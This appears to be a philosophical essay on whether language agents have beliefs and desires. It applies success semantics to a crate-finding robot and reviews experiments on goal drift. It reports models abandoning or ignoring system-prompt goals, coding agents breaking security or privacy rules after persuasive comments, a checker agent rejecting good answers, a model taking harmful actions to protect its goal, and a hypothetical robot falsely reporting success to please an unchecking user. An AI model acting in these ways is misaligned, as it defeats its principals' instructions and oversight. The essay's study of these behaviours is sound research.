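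Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that a text-only model has never had contact with cats. They reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model. They add that representation doesn't always require the represented thing to be a cause. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading; a drop in air pressure causes both. They are less sure about a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very intelligent octopus listens in on the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people using it. They think that whether the octopus understands messages about a newly invented catapult depends on facts about its internal states that the story doesn't provide.

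If they are right, a success semanticist can use correlation to explain the model's grasp of the word "crate", take the desire from the written sentence, and use success to interpret everything the agent then works out about where the crate is. This gives the theory a real use, though a smaller one than explaining all content. Developers can also test the connection between words and things by having the system act. Goldstein and Levinstein mention PaLM-E, which combines a language model with a robotic limb. When someone asks it for a bag of potato chips from the counter, it picks out the chips from the other objects. If it reliably does this wherever the chips are and whatever lies beside them, the words are directing it to chips.

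### Whose goal it is

When a user writes "Find the crate", the agent may also want the crate found, because where a desire comes from doesn't usually determine whose it is. An employee who takes on a project because her manager suggested it may come to want it to succeed, and this desire then explains what she does. Goldstein and Levinstein count it against language agents that their goals come from outside, but success semantics requires only that the desire play this role in the agent.

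A marionette might behave in complicated ways, yet nobody would credit it with desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that this is because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. The person who wrote "Find the crate" had no thoughts about the left door, and may not know there is one, so by this test the crate robot isn't its user's puppet.

The robot could still have a different desire from the one in the file. Training may have given the language model a standing desire to follow its instructions. Changing the file from "find" to "avoid" would then change only its belief about what the user has asked for. This makes little difference to L. If the robot correctly believes that its instruction is to find the crate, going left carries out the instruction exactly when going left leads to the crate. The instruction to avoid the crate likewise adds the condition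 about the right door. L is therefore true in the same row of the table as before. The standing desire stays fixed while the robot's beliefs about its instructions vary, and these beliefs combine with L as a chess program's many states combine with each other.

The two interpretations differ when the robot misreads the instruction. Suppose the user wrote "avoid the crate" and the robot read "find the crate". If the robot wants whatever goal it has read, it wants to find the crate, and its desire is satisfied when it gets there. If it wants to follow its instructions, going to the crate fails to satisfy its desire, because it has a false belief about what they are.

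It matters more whether the model wants to follow instructions or to please the user. Suppose the user never checks and is happy with any report that the robot has found the crate. Then going left and sending the report pleases the user wherever the crate is. If the robot wants only to please the user, L has no bearing on its success, and success semantics gives no reason to think L is about the crate.

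### Playing a part

A novelist can work out what her characters would do, given the beliefs and desires she imagines for them, but the characters don't actually have beliefs or desires. A language model that continues a backstory it is given seems to be doing something similar, so a language agent may be only a character that the model is writing.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer this with the puppet test. A novelist has thoughts about each thing her character does, and these explain why the character does it. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't say enough about why the language agent passes the test. If the agent acts as it does because the language model represents what the person in the backstory would do next, the model seems related to the agent as a novelist is to her character. Their best answer is probably in their comparison of the model to a cerebral cortex. A woman's plans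 also depend on her brain's representations of what she is about to do, but she isn't a puppet, because her brain is part of her. The model is likewise part of the agent. This answer works if the model has no purposes apart from the agent's, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model alone has desires stable enough to make it an agent.

Playing a role doesn't always change what a belief is about. An actor playing a burglar has to find the drawer the script calls for, and her belief about where it is has the same content as a real burglar's. Similarly, a model playing a competent programmer while connected to real files has to know where those files are. The difference is in what completes the task. Someone really looking for a crate is satisfied by finding one, while someone only playing that role may be satisfied by a convincing scene in which a crate turns up.

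The objection is strongest for a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, without reinforcement learning. If it were put into the loop with the file and the notes, it might well write sensible plans, because texts about people with goals tend to continue with sensible plans. Most of the theories in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's survey don't mention training, so they imply that if the base model made the agent behave in the same way, the agent would have the same desires. Butlin would disagree, because on his view the model's training was the wrong kind to produce an agent.

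However the dispute about history is settled, the present behaviour of such an agent gives reason for doubt. If someone added to the file that the robot always picks the wrong door, a base model would probably send the robot through the wrong door, because that fits the story. If so, the written goal was guiding the model only as one fact among others about a character, and its choices were meeting the standard of fitting the text. L would then be about which door suits the story. But as long as nothing in the text works against the goal, the sentence "Find the crate" might make the robot go left, go right or open a cupboard, depending on what it had noted. That would pass Ward's test for representing an outcome. A base model in a loop could therefore have something like a desire, though a fragile one.

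### Stable dispositions

Later training makes language models less fragile, but it isn't clear by how much. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. As evidence for such dispositions, they cite coding agents, which break a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails. As evidence against, they mention that the models' goals come from outside, that each session starts without memory of the last, and that training may produce a patchwork of shallow tendencies instead of a coherent set of aims. They think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour.

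They suggest two possible replies. Each session might be a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another is writing. Or there might be one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, that different outputs serve in different sessions.

If each session is a separate agent, it may only ever have one main desire, and its beliefs would have as little content as the first crate robot's. A success semanticist can avoid this by also counting the desires the session would have had with a different prompt, since Whyte's principle covers any desire with which a belief would combine. On the other reply, the model has one desire and many beliefs, and the risk is that all those beliefs turn out to be about what pleases users.

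### Whether models keep to a stated goal

Several experiments bear on how stable written goals are. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made language models manage a simulated investment fund. A system prompt, the text that a developer places before the conversation, told the model either to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or to maximize profit. The model then received emails and news articles that pressed it towards the other goal but never instructed it to change. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that the model invested in line with its goal. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, for example, the score was 0.2.

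When the prompt simply stated the goal, the drift scores for four models were between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. The messages worked best when they appealed to values that training encourages, for instance by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds.

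In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit for a while in order to cut emissions later, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of what they have apparently been doing, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

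*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a strongly worded goal, these models showed practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. The result also depended on the task, since most models recovered well after taking over from a drifted model in a simulated emergency department, where the goal was to put insured patients first.

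In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, though Claude usually adopted it when it could reason at length first. This is a problem for the view that a desire is a sentence in the agent's memory, because the prompt now stated only the emissions goal and the models still pursued profit.

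Some failures that look like a change of goal probably come from false beliefs about the goal. Several models bought the right shares with new money but kept the wrong ones they already held. When Menon and colleagues stated explicitly that the budget included existing holdings, GPT-5 mini went from following the goal imperfectly to following it consistently. It had apparently wanted to do what the prompt required but misunderstood the requirement. The other models improved only slightly or not at all.

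The researchers also put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in the user's first message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally followed the user. One explanation is that the models that followed the user have a standing desire to help the user, which would count against treating the system prompt's goal as what they want. But Menon and colleagues point out that a model might also switch goals because it suspects it is being tested and thinks the test rewards flexibility.

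Trained values can also conflict with a written instruction. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, with a rule in the system prompt that favoured one value over another. One rule was to save time by skipping a security check. Comments in the code gave reasons to break the rule, and some were written as if by security reviewers or auditors. The researchers ran each condition ten times with each of three models. GPT-5 mini at first followed the rule to skip the check, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. By contrast, comments about usefulness led Grok Code Fast 1 to break a rule that protected privacy.

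An agent that wanted only to do as its employer wished might also break the old rule, because a notice from an auditor is evidence of what the employer now wants. Breaking the rule therefore doesn't by itself show that GPT-5 mini desires security more than it desires to follow its prompt. The difference between the two directions makes the employer's wishes less likely to be the full explanation, though the comments on the two sides were different texts and may not have been equally convincing.

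Agents fail in other ways over longer periods. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that is supposed to check answers but rejects good ones because it puts its own task above the goal that task was meant to serve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports on a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it lost track of what it was doing and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to how full the model's memory was.

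A written goal can influence a model without overriding everything else. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked one open model to choose between doing some harm and losing its assigned goal. The model leaned more towards the harm when it judged the goal more important, and less when the harm was more severe. The two effects were roughly additive. At least in answers to short questions, the goal behaved as one would expect a desire of a certain strength to behave alongside others.

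The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks usually offered only two goals. Even so, the results support treating a written goal as a desire only while it is guiding the model.

An agent's goal can drift without changing the content of its other beliefs. In the privacy tasks of Saebo and colleagues, one setting in the code sends out users' records with their personal details, and another removes the details first. Suppose an agent has a state that registers which setting is which. This state leads it to choose the setting that keeps the details under a rule that favours usefulness, and the other setting under a rule that favours privacy. The state relates to the two settings as L did to the two doors when the robot could have either instruction, and it keeps its content if the agent slides from one goal to the other halfway through the job. An observer can then be fairly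 sure what the agent believes about the setting, but much less sure whether it broke the rule because it cared about privacy or because it believed that its employer had changed the rule.
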